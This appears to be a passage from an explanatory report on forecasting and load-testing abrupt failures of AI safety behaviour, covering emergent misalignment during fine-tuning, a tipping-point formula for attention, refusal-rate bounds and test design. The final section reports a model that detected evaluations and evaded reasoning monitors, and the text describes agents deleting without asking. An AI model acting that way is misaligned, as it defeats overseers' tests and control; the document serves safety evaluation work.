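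| Speed of recovery | A way to disturb the system and watch it return | Before a continuous transition or the disappearance of a state |
| Internal activations | Access to the model's internal state and a healthy model for comparison | Sometimes very early, but without showing where the behaviour will fail |

Spread across prompts takes much less compute to measure than spread across seeds, but prompts differ in difficulty, so a wide spread at one load is only weak evidence that a collapse is near. A tester would look for a spread that widens with load by more than chance would produce.

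Recovery can be measured only in a system that feeds its output back into itself. A neuron that labels each input once has no resting state to return to, so its margin is the better signal. A language model reads its own earlier output, so a tester could insert one mistake into an agent's history, such as a deletion made without asking, and count how many actions pass before the agent asks again. If that number grew with the load, it might be a warning of collapse, but there seems to be no published test of this.

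### Early signs during fine-tuning

Some changes appear before the harmful behaviour does. *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on every saved checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, during fine-tuning on medical and maths data with varying amounts of misaligned material. In the medical runs, hallucination (making up false information) rose sharply about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour appeared. Hallucination also rose in the maths runs, but no malicious behaviour followed.

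A developer who stopped training whenever hallucination rose would therefore have prevented the malicious behaviour in the medical runs but stopped the maths runs because of a false alarm. Hallucination may have risen first in the medical runs simply because, if the data contained false advice, the model was learning to give false answers directly, while malice had to spread from that advice to other subjects. Hallucination and malice might appear in a different order with data that taught something else.

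Internal activations can change earlier still. An exploratory experiment with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters mixed bad medical advice into good advice, at doses from 5 to 100 per cent of the training data. It compared the direction of each model's internal state in one middle layer with that of a model trained only on good advice. The difference at a dose of 5 per cent was 28 per cent as large as at the full dose, and at 10 per cent it was 45 per cent as large. With ordinary open-ended questions, AI judges noticed a meaningful change in behaviour only at the full dose. With questions that an AI agent had optimised to expose bad behaviour, they first noticed one at 50 per cent. The most revealing questions offered a fixed choice, raised the stakes, or mentioned a precaution that seemed to make the risky option acceptable.

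Changes in the activations revealed the bad data but did not forecast the dose at which behaviour would change. The activations shifted most at the smallest doses, where behaviour hardly changed, and showed no distinct change near 50 per cent. They would also differ somewhat between two models trained on the same good advice with different seeds, so a developer would need to know how large that difference is before treating a small drift as a warning.

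### A formula for the moment of switching

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025), two physicists at George Washington University, proposed a formula for when a model's output will switch from desirable to undesirable. They first derived it for a single, simplified attention head, which represents every item in the conversation as an arrow. In the notation of their later papers, A is the prompt, B a desirable output and D an undesirable one.

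The head forms a weighted average c of all the arrows so far. The weight of each item is proportional to e raised to the power of its dot product with the latest item. The next output is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with c. Suppose the head has already produced n desirable outputs. The latest item is then B, so the prompt has a weight of e^(A·B) and the outputs together have a weight of n e^(B·B). The two options tie when c·B = c·D, which means

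e^(A·B) (A·B − A·D) = n e^(B·B) (B·D − B·B).

Solving for n gives the number of desirable outputs before the switch:

n* = [(A·B − A·D) e^(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. For a longer prompt, the top of the fraction becomes a sum over all its items.

If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is undesirable. If A·B is larger, the output starts out desirable and stays that way unless B·D is larger than B·B. In that case, the prompt supports B, but each desirable output adds a little support for D. As outputs accumulate, the prompt's share of the attention shrinks until the output becomes undesirable.

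Johnson and Huo chose the arrows A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5) as an illustration. In this example, the conversation so far consists of A, two other remarks, and A again. If the two other remarks both have the arrow (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula predicts a switch from B to D after one desirable output. If they both have the opposite arrow, (−0.2, −0.2), it predicts the switch after four. In the second case, B's lead over D after each desirable output is 0.056, 0.025, 0.005 and −0.008. The lead shrinks smoothly even though the output changes abruptly, so it could serve as a warning.

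### How well the formula has done

Real models have many heads and layers, so Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, used an approximation that treats whole sentences as single items. They found the arrows for B and D by averaging a model's internal state, just before its last layer, over six desirable and six undesirable phrases. They tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. But always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 cases. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right in each case would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time.

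In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and asked each of the seven models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 if two cases close to the boundary are excluded. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the theory to many layers. They report the same 19 of 21 and include class imbalance among the caveats.

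Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the journal *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports the two physicists' suggestion that future phones could have a built-in warning light based on a few simple calculations. It also describes a test in which they asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. The models gave an undesirable answer to every question in one order and only acceptable answers in the other.

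These accuracy figures cover only the choice between an immediate and a delayed switch, which is much easier to predict than the exact step. The method also makes its forecast after the model has written one token. It fails on negation because "The Earth is not flat" contains nearly the same words as the false claim and so has a similar arrow. It also requires access to the model's internal state and a set of phrases for each topic.

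Johnson and Huo could only compare general patterns for commercial chatbots, because the chatbots' internal states are not public. They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The more undesirable content a conversation already contained, the more likely the next reply was to be undesirable, while conversation length made almost no difference. This agrees with the formula's general prediction, but the analysis used message labels and did not measure any arrows.

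The formula describes competition within attention, not storage. It has no term for capacity or the number of stored patterns, so a model with plenty of spare capacity could switch in the same way. Developers therefore can't use it to predict how many facts or instructions a model can take on before its refusals fail. The more useful idea for monitoring is to track how far one answer leads another as a conversation develops.

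### What a perfect test score rules out

Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million harmful requests would still produce about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests without a failure.

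The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the test repeats 30 requests 100 times each, and the model either always refuses a given request or never does, the developer has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10 per cent.

Even a very large test applies only to the load at which the developer ran it. Perfect scores with 10 and 20 instructions put no limit on the failure rate with 40. To say anything about untested loads, the developer needs a quantity that changes measurably before failures appear. Suppose that a model's refusal margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that the model complies whenever the margin falls below zero:

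| Average margin | Failure rate | Failures expected in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3 |

With 100 requests at each load, the developer would probably see no failures at the first load and perhaps none at the next. But the developer could use the same requests to measure the average margin to within about 0.4, which is enough to show that it is falling. The calculation depends on the margins following a bell curve, and a few unusual requests with very small margins could fail much earlier than it predicts.

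### Designing a load test

A load test should cover one behaviour and increase one kind of load at a time. Take an agent that should ask before every deletion, and let the load be the number of other standing instructions in its prompt. The tester gives it the same set of tasks with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 instructions, using instructions that don't contradict each other or the rule about deletions. At each load, the tester records:

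- how often the agent deletes something without asking, counted per deletion and not per task
- the margin between asking and deleting at each decision, kept separate for each task
- how often the rule still holds when the tester rewords it or moves it elsewhere in the prompt
- how many actions the agent takes after an inserted mistake before it asks again

Tests should continue past the load expected in normal use, until the behaviour fails. Otherwise the developer learns only that the limit is above the highest load tested. If the agent asks reliably with 40 instructions and almost never with 80, the tester can try 60 and then keep halving the interval. Three such tests narrow the interval from 40 instructions to 5. If the behaviour still drops steeply within that interval, the drop would count as an abrupt collapse, whatever the cause.

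The developer can then set an operating limit well below the point of failure. After any compression or further fine-tuning, the developer needs to repeat the test on the version customers will use, because two compressed versions of one model can differ in their refusals even when they use the same number of bits.

### What could defeat such a test

The effects of different loads can add up. In the example with the bell curve, suppose that a long prompt and compression each lower the average margin from 6 to 4. Either alone raises the failure rate to 2.3 per cent. If the two reductions add, the average margin falls to 2 and the failure rate rises to 16 per cent, far more than one would expect from testing each load separately. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five levels each of prompt length, number of instructions, compression and fine-tuning make 625 combinations,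 and running 3,000 trials of each would take almost 1.9 million trials. A more realistic plan is to test the combinations that customers use, plus a few in which several loads are high at once.

Outside testers often cannot see a model's activations or the scores of its possible answers. They can instead ask the same question many times and watch for refusals starting to become unreliable. If the service lets them edit the conversation, they can also insert a mistake and measure how the model recovers. Both methods need many more trials than reading a margin directly, and neither reveals much while the model still gives the same answer every time.

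The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. According to OpenAI's system card of November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The sampling bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and if that assumption is false, no number of trials can correct the error.

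Load tests may be especially easy to recognise, since few real users send 80 unrelated instructions or a random list of words. A tester could instead replay real work sessions, with the users' permission, and raise the load by choosing longer and busier ones. The developer could also take the same measurements in everyday use. If the agent asks before deleting anything more often in the test than in real sessions with equally long prompts, the test results are too optimistic.
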